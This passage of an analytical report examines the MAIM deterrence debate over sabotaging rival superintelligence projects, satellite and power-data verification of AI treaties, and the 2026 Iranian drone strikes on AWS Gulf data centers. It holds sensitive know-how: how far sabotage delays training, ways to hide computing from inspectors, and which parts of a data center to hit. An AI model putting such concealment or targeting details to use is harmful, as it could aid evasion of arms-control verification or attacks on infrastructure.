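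Hendrycks and Khoja respond that red lines do not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Laws also use vague terms such as "reasonable." Governments could begin with a rough warning, clarify it through talks, and use mild sabotage to show that a rival had gone too far.

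Their power grid example has an important weakness. The threshold for retaliation is vague, but everyone would know if the grid went down. A government watching for an intelligence recursion might be unsure both what the threshold was and whether its rival had reached it.

Inspections could settle part of that uncertainty, but Abecassis argues that MAIM's way of obtaining them is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but it concerns a red line that nobody can monitor until the inspectors arrive. Hendrycks and Khoja instead see a gradual process, in which ordinary spying supports the first threats and the danger of those threats then gives both sides a reason to accept more openness.

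A government could use satellite images as grounds for requesting an inspection. Suppose a rival had promised not to expand a campus, and images showed what looked like three new data halls. If the buildings turned out to be warehouses, the mistake would have led to one unnecessary inspection. The same mistake would be far worse if the government had attacked the campus because of the images.

Abecassis would move the red line to an earlier and more visible stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in data centers to train leading models. Images would be much more useful at that stage. But the restriction would also cover much harmless AI work, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues try to target only the most dangerous projects. Several countries already have large AI campuses, so a red line based on their existence would require governments to freeze or shrink an established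 industry.

### Whether destroying known sites would stop a project

Even a correct warning would be of limited use if sabotage didn't work, and Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually only slow a project down. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version of the model if something damages the current one. Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's enrichment program, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on chips spread across several companies and sites would have similar trouble reaching every chip.

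A simple calculation gives a sense of the possible delay. If algorithms keep making training three times as efficient each year, and the owner replaces none of the destroyed chips, the time needed to regain the lost ground is:

Delay in years = ln(1 ÷ surviving share of capacity) ÷ ln 3

Destroying half of a country's capacity would set it back about eight months, and destroying 90% would set it back about two years. If publicly known sites held 46% of the country's capacity, the same share that Epoch AI's database covers worldwide, destroying all of them would set it back about seven months. Rebuilding would shorten these delays, but researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a large loss would probably slow the algorithmic progress built into the formula. An intelligence agency would also know of more sites than Epoch AI does.

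The threat of delay is a weak deterrent because the stakes are high. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman and his colleagues at the research organization RAND, who objected that a country that gave up its project would lose about as much as one whose project was sabotaged. As with cheating on an agreement, the threat deters only if the chance of being stopped exceeds the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

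If failure means losing only the project itself, the penalty is zero, and only sabotage that was certain to succeed would deter. If success were worth 100 and failure carried an additional penalty of 25, the chance of being stopped would have to exceed 80% to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that failure would have more serious consequences than that. A country determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its sites, leaving less for research, and would face increasingly severe attacks. It would also have revealed its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They add that MAIM is meant to hold off superintelligence only for some years, while governments build a more reliable system. In their view, attackers could also disrupt the supply of new chips for months or years.

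These replies make delay more valuable, but they would also make targets of chip factories, power plants and other assets beyond the sites in the pictures. Abecassis warns that threats of such broad punishment carry a greater risk of uncontrolled war.

### Wargames and official positions

Abecassis reports results from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act out a crisis over advanced AI. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both then continued more slowly. He had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

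He calls this a limited sample and does not say how many games it includes. The outcome of a game also depends on how effective its designers assume sabotage is. The games are some evidence that players readily turn to covert attacks, but weaker evidence that such attacks would only slow a real project.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the project's giant desert data center would be "easily observed by satellite" and open to attack, so China would not wait quietly for the project to succeed.

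According to Rehman, the United States has no declared policy that would put private AI companies off limits to attack or extend its nuclear protection to important computing infrastructure. He suggests that the US government name the laboratories an enemy must not attack, and perhaps add some laboratories and data centers to its list of critical infrastructure. Publishing such a list would warn attackers away from the most important sites but also reveal which sites those are.

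Abecassis asked in April 2025 why governments weren't already threatening or sabotaging rival AI programs, apart from restricting exports. They may not yet have believed superintelligence was close, or they may have begun covert sabotage without outsiders knowing. The kind of public evidence discussed here could not distinguish between these explanations.

### What treaty proposals ask of satellites and power data

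Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements. Six would use satellite surveillance to find hidden computing capacity, and five would monitor power consumption. Seven would send inspectors to check what known chips are doing.

The table compares four of these proposals.

| Proposal | Role of satellites | Role of power data | Main work on site |
|---|---|---|---|
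| Wasil and colleagues | Find undeclared data centers by shape and heat | Estimate how much computing a site does | Measure the site and check its hardware |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Support the tracking of chips | Little use against small, scattered sites | Count chips, install cameras, check workloads |
| Baker and colleagues | Suggest places to inspect | Coarse readings as a supplement, detailed sensors near the chips | Check declared work against measurements |
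| Scher and colleagues | Help locate existing chips | Help locate chips, then monitor declared sites | Inspectors, cameras and repeat runs of declared work |

Wasil and colleagues, writing in 2024, were the most hopeful about remote observation. They considered infrared images especially promising for finding concealed data centers, and thought a fairly accurate measurement of a site's energy use could be used to estimate its computation. But they recognized that an owner could bury the site, pump its heat into a large body of water, or place it inside a power plant. They also thought coarse energy readings might reveal only large violations. Even inspectors would probably need chips that logged their own activity to detect an unauthorized training run.

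In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart instead recommend tracking chips from the factory, with monitoring of data center construction as an addition. For example, if a state divided 100,000 H100s among 20 sites, each site would need only about 6 MW, too little for satellites to find it reliably. They think a government could easily afford this even if it made training 30% more expensive.

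They also argue that a treaty based on buildings would require inspecting too much. In 2024, more than 80% of the electricity used by data centers went to work other than AI, though that share has probably fallen since. Some of those buildings run classified government networks, which no state would want to open to foreigners. Chips are a narrower target for inspection, and fewer than 20 factories produced the advanced ones. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and install cameras without waiting for new technology.

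Koopmanschap and Barten note that if chip tracking worked and every new chip went straight into a monitored site, governments would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the treaty began. Satellites would then be most valuable at the start, because that search would have to cover all the chips sold before tracking existed.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. A verifier has to confirm that declared models came from the declared work, that test results are genuine, that every known data center's activity is accounted for, and that no large hidden sites exist. Satellite images help only with the last. The six main methods they propose all rely either on hardware at the chips, such as built-in security features, or on people, such as whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

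The plan relies more on power data than on satellites, but a meter at the edge of the site would not be enough. It would place sensors on individual chips or server racks, so that verifiers could compare the measured activity with the work the owner declared. One sensor per chip would require producing and installing millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise, so some undeclared computing could go undetected.

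Satellites can still help indirectly, because hiding from them can mean letting more people in on the secret. An owner who puts a data center underwater to avoid cameras has to hire one of the few companies that know how to build it, and anyone there who knows about the project could report it. Developing a leading model already involves many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini named 1,254. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that AI could reduce the number of people needed, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

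The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, from the same institute as Abecassis's essay, is the strictest of the four. Besides limiting unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, it would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. At the efficiency assumed above, Abilene could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 minutes, so daily satellite images could not be used to enforce the ban.

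Scher and colleagues say that measuring power, heat and network traffic from a site's perimeter would give only "some clues" about what the chips were doing. They therefore propose putting inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measuring devices inside. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to check whether the owner had described it honestly.

If these checks left too much doubt, the owner would have to turn the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Outside observation could be more useful here, because a large campus that kept releasing heat when it was supposed to be off would look suspicious in thermal images. A lack of visible heat would be less certain evidence that all the chips were off, because a few active racks in an otherwise idle campus might not show.

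The draft also reproduces part of MAIM's bargain. Parties would gather their chips at declared sites, and governments could eventually use force against a state that broke the rules. Rivals would know where almost all of each other's AI computing was, making it easier to verify compliance and to attack. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centers. That would protect some secrets, but it could leave rivals less certain about the sites that worry them most.

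## Attacks on data centers in 2026 and the part played by imagery

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran responded with drones and missiles, and on March 1 it hit data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to Tom's Hardware, the Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, a company that rents out computing from very large data centers.

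These were general cloud sites, not campuses for training AI models. But both kinds of site are large and immobile, with fences and guards meant to stop intruders, not drones.

### The strikes of March 1

AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators, according to 404 Media. On March 2, AWS said drones were the cause. Its statement, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*, described direct hits on two sites in the UAE and damage to a third, in Bahrain, from a nearby strike.

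Chan (2026) reported in *Iran’s revenge* that the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and that water used to fight the fires did further damage. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centers far enough apart that one should survive if another fails. Two of the three zones in the UAE region were offline for more than 24 hours, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), and AWS waived its charges there for all of March. Banking, payment and ride-hailing services failed across the Gulf, but the disruption did not spread worldwide the way some of Amazon's software failures had.

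Accounts differ on the time of the attack. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, puts it before sunrise. AWS timed the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which is 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. Satellite images support the later time for at least one building. SynMax's *Ground Truth* (2026) compares images of an AWS data center in the Khalifa industrial zone from March 1 and March 2, and finds that the roof changed between them. The first image needed daylight, so the roof was damaged after sunrise on March 1.

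Repairs have taken far longer than the first outage. MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a republished Wall Street Journal article, reported in September that one AWS site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, with no date for completing repairs. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers in both countries permanently lost data.

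### Whether Iran meant to hit them

RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the sites in the UAE. Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise, and its Shahed drones can easily hit a building as large as a data center. After the attack, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other American companies.

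The case for intent is weaker in Bahrain, although Iran claimed intent most clearly there. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Fars, another Iranian agency, said Iran had struck the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. AWS described only a near miss there and declined to comment on the claim. Iran may have missed its target or presented accidental damage as a success.

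If Fars was right about the motive, Iran attacked partly because it could not see what the computers were doing. The American military uses AWS for some of its work, including running Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence tasks. But RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used these particular buildings. Cloud providers don't publish lists of their clients and can move work from one site to another. It is still not known whether the strikes interrupted any military work.

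Uncertainty about a site's purpose therefore did not protect it. The other motives RUSI suggests required Iran to know even less about a site, only its location and its owner's name. Iran may have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology companies or disrupt daily life.

Under the laws of war, an attacker may strike a data center that serves both soldiers and civilians only if the expected military benefit outweighs the civilian harm. RUSI notes that armed forces can't reliably determine how much an enemy uses such a site, which makes it very difficult to weigh the two.

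### Finding the buildings and judging the damage

AWS names its regions but doesn't usually disclose how many data centers it has. This secrecy offers little protection because, as Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told the Associated Press, the buildings are hard to hide. SynMax published its comparison on March 3, and by then had also examined other data centers in Bahrain and the UAE.

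Iran could have obtained the coordinates from maps, business directories, people in the area or an old satellite image. The published evidence doesn't establish which of these it used.

A detailed image would be more useful for choosing which part of a site to hit. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, said that destroying some of the chillers could take a data center fully offline. In describing the damage, AWS mentioned structures and power but not chillers, so its account gives no sign that Iran chose its aim points this carefully.

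Iran could also learn without satellites that the attack had worked, because AWS's public status page showed which zones had failed and customers reported the outages. Outsiders learned less from the satellite images. Using images with three-meter resolution, SynMax found a change at only one of the data centers it checked. It suggested that any damage too small to see was manageable, and called visual confirmation the most reliable guide to how long a site would be out of use.

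The later repairs cast doubt on that. A building can look mostly intact from above while its servers are wet and have no power, and at least one damaged site in Abu Dhabi was still mostly offline in September.

Fabricated pictures made the damage look much worse than it was. A video posted on TikTok on March 9 claimed to show the ruins of an Amazon data center. Malashenko (2026), in *Fact Check*, found that it was made with Google's AI tools. The video misspelled Amazon's name and showed a person whose head was missing at first and then appeared.

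### The Stargate video and later threats

Around the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets. The Next Web calls them all American, but w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) lists the Emirati company G42 among them. On April 2, Iran said it had struck an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's media office denied it the same day, and The Next Web described the facts as disputed.

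The next day, an Iranian military spokesman, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened American-linked energy and technology sites in the region if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. The video of his speech then singled out Stargate UAE, a campus under construction near Abu Dhabi that OpenAI plans to use.

Iran's video threatening OpenAI's Stargate campus made a satellite view part of the threat. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026) describes a shot that zooms in from space on Google Maps to what looks like empty desert. A caption reads "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The video then cuts to a night-vision view of the campus in the same place.

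The claim that Google was hiding the site is doubtful. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, land clearing began on June 9, 2025, so even an uncensored image taken before then would show bare desert. Iran didn't need a secret source to find the campus, because the companies had announced the project in May 2025 and a commercial image showed two partly constructed buildings by November. The published descriptions of the video don't identify the source of the night view, so that view isn't good evidence that Iran had a recent picture of its own.

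The campus also held no working AI chips at the time, so destroying it would have delayed future capacity without stopping any current computing. Its value to Iran was as a hostage, in Schelling's sense, because threatening it might discourage attacks on Iranian power plants. Iran had not attacked it by April 6. In late November, Epoch AI still listed it as under construction, with the first two buildings due to start operating in December.

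In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced another attack, saying its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Williams (2026), in *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed*, reported that Iran presented the strike as retaliation for American attacks on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin, in Iran. The announcement alone is weak evidence of destruction. The September report that Amazon was repairing a site in Bahrain fits severe damage better than total destruction, though the company may have more than one building there.

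Countries other than Iran also attacked computing infrastructure. RUSI says the United States and Israel attacked Iran's digital infrastructure with physical strikes and cyberattacks, but it does not name the sites. Both attackers have their own reconnaissance satellites, so they would not have had to depend on public addresses. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also reports attacks on data centers in Russia and Ukraine.

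### Foreign satellites and American bases

There is much more evidence about satellite support for Iran's attacks on American military bases than for its attacks on data centers, but that evidence varies greatly in strength.

| Source of images | Evidence of a link to Iranian strikes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| TEE-01B, a Chinese-built satellite that Iran acquired | Leaked Iranian documents, coordinate lists and orbital analysis | How much particular strikes depended on it |
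| Russian satellites | Ukrainian intelligence and other unnamed security sources | Which images Iran received and how it used them |
| MizarVision, a Chinese company | It published images of bases that Iran later attacked | Whether Iran used the images |
| American satellite companies | No public evidence | Whether Iran obtained any images through others |

The Financial Times revealed that the Revolutionary Guard used the satellite TEE-01B. According to L'Orient Today's (2026) summary of the report, the Guard's aerospace force acquired the satellite in late 2024, after its launch from China. Commanders directed it to watch major American bases, and it photographed them in March before and after Iranian strikes. Ifri (2026), a French research institute, concludes that Iran used it to choose targets and assess damage, but Ifri cites the Financial Times, so this is not separate confirmation.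 The two accounts name different Chinese companies as the builder.

The evidence on Russia comes mainly from Ukraine, which has an interest in exposing Russian help to an enemy of the United States. According to a Ukrainian intelligence assessment reported by Balmforth and Irish (2026) in *Russia supplies Iran with cyber support, spy imagery to hone attacks*, Russian satellites surveyed 46 sites in 11 Middle Eastern countries between March 21 and 31. Iran attacked military bases and headquarters within days of the satellites surveying them.

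That pattern is suggestive, but Iran was attacking many bases during those weeks, so some overlap would have occurred by chance. Ynetnews reports that two other security sources, one of them Western, told Reuters that Russia had shared images with Iran. The Middle East Institute says that General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, confirmed that Russia was aiding Iran. This evidence makes Russian help likely, but it does not prove that a Russian image guided any particular missile.

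In July, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Russian satellites were again photographing Gulf bases before Iranian strikes and afterward to assess the damage. FDD's Long War Journal (2026) quotes him as saying the images then appeared in Iran.

Iran is only suspected of using images from the company MizarVision in its attacks. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* notes that Iran attacked several bases, including al-Udeid in Qatar, after MizarVision published images of them, but finds no confirmed evidence that Iran used the images. Al-Udeid is a well-known American base that Iran would probably have attacked anyway.

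None of this shows that a satellite helped Iran hit Amazon's data centers. The Russian surveys described in the Ukrainian assessment took place about three weeks after the March 1 strikes.

### Withholding the pictures

American companies need a federal license to operate imaging satellites, and the government can order them, for national security reasons, to stop collecting or selling images, a power known as shutter control. The government has often preferred other methods. In 2001 it bought exclusive rights to one company's images of Afghanistan, as KeepTrack recounts. It has also limited the resolution of images of Israel, but later relaxed that limit from 2 meters to 0.4 meters because twelve companies in eight countries already sold sharper images.

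In 2026 it relied on requests. Planet Labs first delayed its images of the Middle East by 96 hours, then by 14 days. On April 4 the company began withholding them indefinitely, including those taken since March 9, according to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026). It made exceptions case by case for urgent needs or the public interest.

In an email to customers quoted by The Free Press Journal, Planet said the government had asked all providers to do this "voluntarily." The request was still hard to refuse. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to study conflicts, points out in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) that the government is these companies' biggest customer.

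Another large company, Vantor, said the government had not contacted it. The company applied its own controls, which can limit both new orders and sales of existing pictures of areas where American forces are operating.

In early July, Planet restored access to images of nearly 800 places in Iran, according to InternetUA. By November, however, limits covered wide areas of the Gulf as well as Gaza and Lebanon, including places where American forces are not officially stationed, Abdel-Ghani reported. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il.

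Foreign sources filled part of the gap. In May, the Washington Post counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at American military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged (carried in the Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) explains that the Post started with 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free Sentinel-2 images.

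The restrictions did not stop Iran from seeing the damage, and Iran's own pictures helped the public learn about it. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, observed that China could easily supply images of the same areas. The restrictions may still have denied Iran some useful pictures, but there is no public evidence of how many attacks they prevented.

Gulf governments responded by seeking their own sources of imagery. The UAE now has five radar satellites, which can see at night and through clouds with a resolution of 25 centimeters. They have been in full operation since June 9. Kelevitch argues that this makes the UAE only partly independent, because it built the satellites with the Finnish company Iceye, and Finland follows European export rules.

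Delaying the release of new images can help protect a military base, because aircraft may have left by the time the images come out. It gives much less protection to a data center whose location already appears in older images. Withholding new images could keep an attacker from learning whether a strike had worked, but in March AWS published much of that information on its own status page.

### What journalists and verifiers lost

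The clearest loss was to investigations of the war itself. On February 28 a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing about 175 people, most of them children. Reporters used satellite images and videos to conclude that an American Tomahawk missile was probably responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). News organizations later reported that an American military investigation had reached the same conclusion.

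Such work depended on the kind of images that Planet then withheld. Carlos Gonzalez of the investigative group Bellingcat said even a two-week delay made it harder to establish facts quickly and confidently. Other evidence was scarce too. Iran had imposed a near-total communications blackout, and Gulf governments had detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The same article says there is no evidence that Iran used images from any American satellite company.

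Fewer reliable pictures also make false ones harder to disprove. Early in the war, Iranian media carried images in which AI had added damage to an American base in Bahrain. Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) explains that real satellite images later showed damage to the base, but not the damage in the fake. Someone trying to check a claimed strike on a data center would have the same problem.

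The public record of Stargate UAE also has a gap. Epoch AI updated its entry on November 23, 2026, but the latest satellite image in it is from November 16, 2025. Epoch expects 200 MW of computing to start in December 2026, based partly on how far construction had progressed more than a year earlier. Epoch doesn't explain the lack of newer images in the entry, and the wartime restrictions may not be the cause. A year-old image is a poor basis for judging whether the chips are running, but it would still show an attacker where both buildings are. Withholding images can therefore hinder a verifier more than an attacker.

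### Whether visibility invited the attacks

Iran's attacks show that a government at war may strike a data center whose location it knows. The owner can't move the building, so AWS could only tell customers to move their data and workloads elsewhere. An AI developer could move saved copies of a model, but would need enough free chips at another site to continue a large training run.

It's much harder to say whether visibility made the attacks more likely. Many data centers in the Gulf were about as easy to find as Amazon's, and Iran did not hit most of them. It publicly identified Stargate UAE but apparently did not attack it. Ownership, symbolic value, air defenses and the chance of success could all explain its choices. A fair test would also need similar data centers that Iran didn't know about, and there is no public record of any.

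The attacks have made the risk more concrete for owners and insurers. An analyst quoted by Reuters asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that sites there might need missile defenses. By September, OpenAI still had not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi campus, although reports do not show that the attacks were the reason.

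The strikes are also weak evidence about MAIM, since Iran was attacking commercial sites in neighboring countries, not trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. It had no nuclear weapons, and the United States and Israel were already bombing it, so hitting a data center added little to the danger it faced. If China attacked Stargate Abilene in peacetime, or the United States attacked Horinger, the attacker would start a war with a nuclear-armed country.
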